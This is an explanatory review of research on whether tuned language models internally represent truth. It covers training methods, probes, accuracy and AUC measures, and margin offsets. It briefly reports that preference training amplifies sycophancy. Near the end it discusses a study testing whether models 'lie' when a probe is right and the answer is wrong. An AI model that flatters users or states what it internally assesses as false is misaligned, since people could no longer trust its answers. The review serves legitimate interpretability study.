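# Do RLHF-Tuned Language Models Keep an Internal Sense of True and False? What True-or-False Accuracy Shows

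## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which word comes next. Nearly all the models the public uses have also had further training, some of it based on which of two answers people preferred. If you ask one of these models whether the sentence "The city of Seattle is in France" is true, it will almost certainly answer "false". The example comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on simple statements like this before and after the further training.

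On an optimistic reading, a correct answer is evidence that the model learned what is true from its initial training on text and that later training taught it to say so. Mitchell (2023) gave an early version of this view in *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, a guest lecture for a Stanford course. In that version, the model learns what is true and false from initial training on about a trillion words, then learns to say only the true part from training on human feedback, on about a billion words. Mitchell presented this as a hope about where factual accuracy might come from, then gave a reason for doubt. Deciding whether an answer is accurate is much harder than deciding whether one likes it, so human labels "only weakly encourage truth". Others have gone well beyond Mitchell's hope and concluded that such models know right from wrong.

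### How a tuned model comes about

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. This produces a base model. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true, and the text contains many mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

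A base model also has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction tuning applies the same next-word training to examples of requests followed by good responses, until the model reliably responds to a request instead of extending it.

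Then comes preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about forty contractors, used some 13,000 prompts with model answers for instruction tuning, and collected rankings of competing answers on 33,000 prompts. From the rankings they built a reward model, a network that takes a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe fits those numbers so that they predict the raters' choices:

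P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. The last stage uses another 31,000 prompts. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. There is usually also a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

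That formula has no term for truth, which affects the reward only so far as raters notice it and prefer it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often incorrect, since it only has to beat the alternative and both may be wrong. The reward also reflects raters' other preferences. If they favour answers that affirm the user's view, the reward will favour agreement, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

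Lambert gives a pair of outputs that make it look reasonable to expect knowledge of facts to survive tuning undamaged, though they come from a single, easy prompt. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produced the name George W. Bush and then ran on through Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the fact, and most of the visible difference is in style.

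Many models labelled "RLHF" never went through reinforcement learning on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert observes that "RLHF" has colloquially come to cover several overlapping approaches. Recent recipes also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Tülu 3 was trained on roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and then ten thousand prompts whose answers a program could check.

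The mixture of rewards matters for any claim about truth. Shapira and colleagues contrast a reward from a well-built checker, which tracks correctness directly, with one from human comparisons, which reproduces whatever the raters lean towards. If a model trained on both does well on true-or-false questions, we can't tell from its score which reward helped, or whether one did harm that the other repaired. Each study therefore has to specify how its models were trained, as Du and colleagues do. They compare Llama-3.1-8B with its fully trained Instruct version, and separately with a version that had only instruction tuning. The second comparison gives evidence about instruction tuning but not about RLHF. "Tuned model" is the safer general term for a base model after instruction tuning and preference training by any method, because "RLHF-tuned" fits only models shown to have had the preference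 training.

### Tokens, activations, logits and probes

Suppose a language model is given the input "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:". It splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, which can number from a handful to around a hundred. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms every vector. The numbers at any intermediate point are called the model's activations.

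Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that because of this design, the prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the last token. Everything that bears on the answer therefore has to reach that position, here the colon. A final matrix, the output head, converts the vector there into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "TRUE" has a logit of 1 and "FALSE" a logit of 3, then "FALSE" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "TRUE".

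In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) record the difference log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for prompts like this one. The normalising total cancels out, so this difference equals the gap between the two logits, which is −2 in the example. This gap is the margin, and the model favours "true" when it is positive and "false" when it is negative.

A language model computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, between receiving a sentence and producing a one-word answer, and researchers can inspect them. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, in this case whether the statement is true. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. Many probes are linear, which means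 that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. When a linear probe works, true and false statements separate along a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Because a probe is a separate model with its own training, its success shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the language model uses it to choose a word.

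Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factual truth of plain declarative statements. They set aside two things that people easily confuse with it. One is deception, such as a dishonest expression of opinion. The other is compliance, as when a model produces the false statement "Paris is in Egypt" because a user asked for an incorrect answer.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

A single correct answer about Seattle is weak evidence, because a program that answered "false" to everything would also give it. Researchers therefore test many statements, ideally half of them true, and report one or more of three measures.

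True-or-false accuracy is the share of statements that a model correctly labels as true or false. A model that labels 180 out of 200 statements correctly has an accuracy of 90%. If half of the statements are true and half are false, a program that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 50%.

AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two true statements have margins of 3 and 1, and two false ones have margins of 2 and −1, the true statement has the higher margin in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 10 to every margin would not change the AUC, but the model would then answer "true" to all four statements.

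Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8 each and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it gives every answer a probability of 0.99 but gets a tenth of them wrong.

Calibration is evidence that a model is modelling truth only when its probabilities also vary with the statements. A model that assigned 0.5 to every statement in a balanced set would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it could not tell true statements from false ones. The claim in Mitchell's lecture that a well-calibrated model must be modelling what is true and what is false is therefore too strong as stated.

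### From correct answers to "right from wrong"

The optimistic reading is really a chain of four claims:

1. The model labels simple statements correctly.
2. So information about their truth is present in its activations.
3. So that information is usable.
4. So the model knows right from wrong.

Each claim can fail while the one before it holds.

If a model labels test statements more accurately than chance, something inside it must correlate with truth on those statements, but that may be another property that happens to coincide with truth on that test. In true sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", the two names often occur together, so familiarity alone would separate true sentences from false ones rather well. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to such a sentence and whether it is true. When the sentences included the word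 "not", the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A model that relied on familiarity would therefore do very well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark argue from further tests that larger models encode more than this, which accuracy on the plain sentences could not have shown.

Information can also be present without being usable. A signal is usable if it is reliable on statements other than those used to find it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes whose signal was not usable in this sense. Other researchers had trained the probes, which scored over 80% on a set of common facts with no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

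It also matters who relies on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation both to play the role of a belief in the model's workings and to be useful to people interpreting the model. A representation can meet one requirement without the other. A probe might read truth from activations that have no effect on the model's answers, which would help an outside reader but play no part in the model's behaviour. Or the answers might depend on a signal in a form that no one has yet decoded. Testing a probe on unfamiliar topics and sentence forms shows whether an outside reader can rely on it, while altering the signal and watching the output shows whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark altered the signal in LLaMA-2 models by shifting activations along a truth direction, which moved the models' answers on false statements towards "TRUE".

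The last claim relies on an ambiguity. "Right" and "wrong" can mean correct and incorrect, or morally right and morally wrong. "The city of Seattle is in France" is wrong only in the first sense. A true-or-false test on cities, numbers or Spanish vocabulary measures only that first sense. Being good at recognizing false statements doesn't make someone moral, since a competent swindler needs that skill too. Lambert, discussing what one can learn from people's recorded preferences, invokes Hume's point that an "ought" does not follow from an "is", and the point applies even more strongly here.

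Tuned models may still have moral dispositions. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was honest and harmless as well as helpful, and preference training shapes how models behave. But testing for those dispositions requires looking at conduct separately, because a model with a perfect score on geography might still write a false reference for a job applicant if someone asked for it.

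## How often tuned models get true-or-false questions right

Tuned models usually label simple statements correctly. The best current models get more than nine in ten right when the statements are about well-documented facts, but fewer when the facts are obscure or when judging a long argument.

### Scores on recent models

The highest recent score comes from a task that requires little recall, because systems check scientific claims against supplied evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a competition entry that combined models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It reached 96.2% on the development set, under a measure that scores claims in pairs.

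Small open models judging from memory do less well. Nguyen and Salim tested models on 900 statements, half of them true (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, 2026). They introduced each statement as something the user believes and asked whether it was true. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.7% correctly, and Qwen 3.5 9B answered 85.3% correctly.

How often a fact appears in training text strongly affects how accurately models judge it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested models on closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which many pages repeat, and on NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat. The OpenAI and Google models they tested were more than 90% accurate on the closing prices. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect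 ones. The models had trouble with lottery numbers from every year from 2002 to 2024.

Judging mathematical proofs is harder still, since the model has to find a flaw instead of recognising a fact. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on valid proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones) from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

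The broadest comparison on everyday facts is slightly older. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) wrote 13,000 questions that present true and false statements in several wordings, and tested 15 models on them. They then extended the study to 24 models and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), divides the models at May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. GPT-4o and later models labelled 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones correctly. Earlier models labelled 84.8% and 71.5% correctly, so most of the improvement was in rejecting false statements. The figures for false statements may be slightly too high, because the 2024 version also accepted "undeterminable" as a correct answer when a statement was false.

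The study also found that models were much less accurate when asked about a user's false beliefs, which is easy to mistake for a failure of true-or-false judgement. If a user writes "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?", the right answer is yes, whether or not p is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when p was true but only 64.4% of the time when p was false. Nature Asia puts the average difference across the newer models at 34.3%. However, stating the belief first did not make GPT-4o less accurate when the question was "Is it true that p?" It labelled 93.4% of the false claims correctly with the stated belief and 91.4% without it.

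To find out why models get the question about belief wrong, Nguyen and Salim had another model classify a sample of the reasoning that ten open models wrote before answering. In 42.9% of the sample, the models checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, they answered correctly only 25.1% of the time when they did this, against 75.8% when they did not. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases like "I believe" and "I think". The models could report the belief, but by default they often judged whether the claim was true instead, so if anything, their lower accuracy on false claims came from judging truth too readily.

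### The format of Kadavath and colleagues

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early version of the true-or-false test at Anthropic. Their prompt gave a question ("Who was the first president of the United States?"), a proposed answer ("George Washington"), and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They took the questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, and used each one twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen incorrect answer, so half of the proposed answers were correct.

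The models were base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Accuracy and calibration both rose with capability, and the largest model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. This supports the part of the optimistic reading that concerns pretraining, because these models could judge proposed answers before anyone had trained them on human preferences. It is not evidence about what preference training does to that ability. (The researchers did look briefly at the calibration of RLHF-tuned versions, which was poor until they rescaled the probabilities.)

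Kadavath and colleagues moved to true-or-false questions because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking the option that looks best next to the others, without being able to tell whether any one of them is correct. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which makes comparing the options less helpful, accuracy on the exam-style test MMLU fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

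### Scores before and after preference training

The recent scores above don't show how much of the models' accuracy comes from tuning and how much from pretraining, because the researchers did not test the same models before tuning. Some studies have compared models before and after tuning, but on multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about true-or-false accuracy.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so OpenAI concluded that RLHF does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Some individual exam scores changed much more. The score rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, but fell from 91.4%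 to 86.2% on SAT mathematics and from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got a much less reassuring result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. They trained four small open models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. Each model first had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then either reinforcement learning or DPO. On the test, the models had to pick the one correct answer out of four or five. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all models and both methods. That figure is probably relative, like the paper's other percentages, so a model at 40% would drop to 30%. Most of the drop came from the supervised fine-tuning rather than the preference step that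 followed.

These results are limited by the models' size and age. The largest Pythia model tested has 6.9 billion parameters, and the training data contained nothing aimed at factual accuracy. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models but did not test any. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) has since repeated the comparison on a newer, larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried a variant of DPO that adds supervision on factual correctness.

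| Training given to Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA questions right, one correct option |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% |
| Factuality-aware DPO | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on factually correct answers | 39.3% |
| The same fine-tuning, then standard DPO | 45.2% |
| The same fine-tuning, then factuality-aware DPO | 56.1% |

Ordinary preference training still lowered the score, though much less than in the small models. When the training also rewarded factual correctness, the score rose above its starting point. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the score by more than ten points, which agrees with what Li and colleagues saw at that stage. The same fine-tuned model got the highest marks of all for answers it wrote in its own words, so training can make a model better at writing good answers but worse at picking them out.

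Tuning had no consistent effect on accuracy in these comparisons. GPT-4's average hardly changed, the small models got worse, and Qwen2.5-14B improved or declined depending on what the training rewarded. Newer models in the Suzgun study rejected more falsehoods than older ones, but developers also improved pretraining over the same period, so tuning may not explain the rise.

### How a score can mislead

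Suppose a test has 90 true statements and 10 false ones. A program that always answers "true" scores 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two kinds of statement equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of true statements accepted + share of false statements rejected) / 2

The program accepts every statement as true, so it gets 100% of the true statements and 0% of the false ones right. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 50%, the same as guessing.

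The older models in the Suzgun study have a balanced accuracy of about 78%. On the test with 90 true statements, they would score 0.9 × 84.8% + 0.1 × 71.5%, or about 83.5%, which is worse than the 90% a program would get by always answering "true". The same models would score about 73% on a test with 10 true statements and 90 false ones. Davidson and colleagues adjust for the mix of statements by subtracting the score of the better constant answer, which would leave the older models at minus 6.5 points on the first test. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no", so it is best to report accuracy on true and false statements separately as well.

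Accuracy on false statements also depends on how the statements were made. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". They tested this effect by asking models whether a song held a given position in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Some false versions used a random song from that week's top ten, and others used a song that had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. Models rejected the songs from neighbouring weeks significantly less often, especially when the gap was one week. Randomly chosen wrong answers, like those Kadavath and colleagues used, are therefore likely to give higher scores than errors that people actually make.

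Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In the study of mathematical proofs, one of three prompts lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it made models reject correct proofs. The proofs were the same, so a score from one prompt reflects the prompt as well as the model. Negation is a particularly useful rewording because it shows when a model is judging a sentence by how familiar it sounds, as with Marks and Tegmark's city sentences.

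A high score may also reflect recall if the statements and their labels were in the model's training text. The test itself can reveal the labels too. The SciTrue team discovered that the order in which the competition's organisers released the claims showed which were correct, and had to remove this information from their system. Researchers can guard against memorised items by keeping questions private or by inventing facts that no training text contains.

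A single test score also gives little idea of how consistently a model answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple instruction. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all four tries at all four variants, or sixteen answers, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. These are not true-or-false questions, so the figures do not carry over directly, but the method would.

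If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of groups (0.97 to the 16th power). The actual figure is higher because a model often fails the same question repeatedly while answering its variants correctly. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Small differences in single-try accuracy also grow when all sixteen answers have to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

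Kelly and colleagues also found some signs of memorisation. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. A true-or-false test built from familiar facts would rarely reveal these errors, because the familiar answer on such a test is usually right.

### What judging implies about generating

People mostly use language models to produce answers, not to label them, so it matters whether a model that labels answers well also produces them well. On the basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 84% when judging scores but produced the right score only 50% of the time. If one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one, the model accepts only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

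Davidson and colleagues traced this difference to training. They invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models could distinguish correct from incorrect versions of a fact before they could produce it themselves. With further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Accepting the old answer was now a false positive, since the new training text did not indicate that it no longer held.

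A theorem connects judging and generating for base models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine a test in which half of the items are valid responses drawn from the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The base model serves as the judge in an indirect way: if it gives a response a probability above a certain threshold, the response counts as "valid", and otherwise as an "error". No one asks the model for a verdict in words. The result is

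err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, |E| is the smallest number of erroneous ones, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of the training text those responses make up. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the model to do worse when the text has them.

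The bound follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. Each error the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, at least a tenth of the model's output is wrong. If the judge rejects valid responses, the training text contains them but the model rarely produces them, so the probability they should have had must go elsewhere. Valid responses below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, and if the model is well calibrated, at most δ moves above the threshold. The rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid responses and errors each make up half of the test.

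A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a base model misjudges 20% of the test items and δ is 2%, then at least 40% − 0.5% − 2%, or about 37%, of its answers about birthdays are wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen, and some misjudgement is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% wrong.

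For a question with only two possible answers, this bound is useless, because |V|/|E| is then 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice with C options and exactly one right answer:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

The quantity opt is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same design could reach, with any parameters and any threshold. On questions with two options, the model's error rate in answering is at least opt.

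These results limit how well a model can generate answers when it judges them badly, but they don't guarantee that a model that judges well will also generate well. For example, a base model asked for someone's birthday might give the right date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half. If it accepts both dates as a judge and rejects the other 363, it misjudges only one test item in 728. Its accuracy as a judge is 99.9% and δ is zero, yet half of its answers are wrong. The test draws wrong dates at random, so it rarely includes the one the model keeps producing. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice: base models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people.

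Tuning weakens the connection further. The theorem relies on the small δ that pretraining tends to produce, and δ may not stay small after reinforcement learning. A tuned model can therefore make fewer errors than the bound suggests, for example by answering "I don't know", but its developers may also have trained it to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under that scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", even if the model would label the same guess "false" when asked to judge it.

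## How a model's internal evidence becomes the word "true" or "false"

Accuracy scores are based on one-word answers, which contain very little of what the model has computed. Just before it answers, the model has a vector of typically a thousand numbers or more, which it reduces to a choice between two words. This last step can produce the wrong word even when these vectors separate true statements from false ones well.

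### The margin and the threshold

Call the last layer's vector at the final token h. To get a token's logit, the output head takes the dot product of h with a vector for that token, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If u is the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no", the margin is

m = u · h

Under forced choice, the program chooses only between the two answer words and picks the one with the higher logit. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that the answer then depends only on the sign of m. The margin leaves out anything in h that does not change its dot product with u, and the answer also leaves out the size of the margin.

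In an example with invented numbers and two-entry vectors, the vector for "yes" is (2, 0.5) and the vector for "no" is (0.5, −0.5), so their difference u is (1.5, 1). A valid argument produces h = (3, 1), and the margin is 1.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 5.5. An invalid argument produces h = (1.8, 1), and the margin is 3.7. Both margins are positive, so the model answers "yes" both times, with a probability of 99.6% for the valid argument and 97.6% for the invalid one.

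Now suppose that all valid arguments have margins near 5.5 and all invalid ones have margins near 3.7. The model's accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, the same as guessing, but it discriminates perfectly, with an AUC of 1, because every valid argument has a higher margin than every invalid one. Its margins have a threshold offset of 4.6, the halfway point between the two groups. Subtracting this offset from every margin leaves about 0.9 for the valid arguments and −0.9 for the invalid ones, which makes every answer correct.

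### A model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues found a real model in a similar position. They took 600 logical arguments, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas, and paired each with a valid conclusion and an invalid one. The two conclusions differed by a single edit, usually a switch between affirmative and negative. The researchers gave the model the premises and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO.

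Qwen3-0.6B, a small tuned model, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, yet the margins had an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the layer 18 activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on proof structures absent from its training data.

To correct the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number on 29 of the proof structures and subtracted it from the margins on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The number was about 2.93, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only knowing that half of the items were valid.

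Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), and the items stayed in roughly the same order. The examples seem to have mostly shifted the margins without making the model much better at logic. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90.2%, higher than any threshold achieved with the original margins. The reasoning therefore probably added information that those margins lacked.

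Larger models from the same family did not have this offset:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower on logic than the 4B model in the free-text row because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the scoring counted them as wrong. It got 93.7% of the others right, and forced choice eliminated the missing answers.

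The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the other two. The output scores therefore already contained most of the information the probe could reveal, but not all of it. On the 82 items the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time.

Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models from three families. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however well the model discriminated between true and false statements. This offset also depended on the wording. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave accuracies of 77% to 83% on phrasings with a similar offset, but 63%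 to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had no preference training, also answered YES almost every time. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and its AUC was 0.91. The small model's offset therefore came from pretraining. The base version of Qwen3-4B was already well centred and 91.4% accurate. Later training may have enlarged the small model's offset, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two versions used different prompt formats. The comparison also doesn't show how RLHF shifts or sharpens margins in other models.

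These experiments used artificial English tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Part of the signal was also unrelated to logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Without the premises, the probe had no way to detect whether the conclusion followed, so it must have relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded. The best evidence of logical checking comes from invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones in different roles. On these, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

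### When moving the threshold does not help

A model that answers no better than chance may have a misplaced threshold, but Villuri and colleagues describe two other possible explanations. Comparing the margin with a probe shows which one applies.

| What is wrong | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Subtract one number |
| A verdict the output misses | Near 0.5 | High | Read the activations |
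| No verdict | Low | Low | None of these |

They tested whether their method could recognise the last case by giving the model an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the correct end of another route, so it couldn't be ruled out without following the moves. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to find. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the model worked out some of the positions but its output missed part of the result. The probe's weak result on the longer routes is reassuring, because a method that found a hidden verdict in every task would be hard to trust.

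Margins can also be in the wrong order, as they were for the larger models when Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model had an AUC of 0.03. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a fitted threshold, because a threshold can't change the order of the margins. The model had evidently separated the conclusions that followed from those that didn't, but attached them to the wrong letters.

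Similar reversals occur with ordinary words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their tuned versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B almost always answered "False", and its margins mostly ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUC of about 0.27. The base version of OLMo 2 7B had an AUC of about 0.71. Yet in both models, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Instruction tuning raised the AUC of both models' answers above 0.99. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already ranked the negated statements perfectly.

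In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models also have trouble when the instructions change what an answer means. They asked four models whether their own answers to test questions were correct, with "No" meaning correct and "Yes" meaning incorrect. The AUC of the models' verdicts was only 0.617. A probe trained under the normal instructions did little better, at 0.640.

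Jang and colleagues then compared the activations for the same item under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which seemed to reflect how the model had to express its answer. When they removed these directions from the probe, its AUC rose to 0.781. They had found the directions without using the reversed instruction, so the improvement did not come simply from fitting the probe to that instruction. The models' assessments of their answers stayed largely the same when the instruction changed, but the word they produced no longer reliably reflected those assessments.

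### Earlier explanations for the gap

Well before anyone measured these offsets, researchers noticed that probes could be more accurate than models' answers, and some concluded that models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested that interpretation on two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The gap between probe and answer accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe was 71.0% accurate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions people typed into a search engine, GPT-J's answers were 61.8% accurate and the probe was 62.5% accurate.

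Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's answers by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe is better on some questions and the model's own answers are better on others. They reserved "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong, and added that they did not mean the term as a claim about intentions. Only the CREAK dataset had a significant number of these cases. On the other datasets, much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions.

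The probe and the model's answers also contained partly different information. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none.

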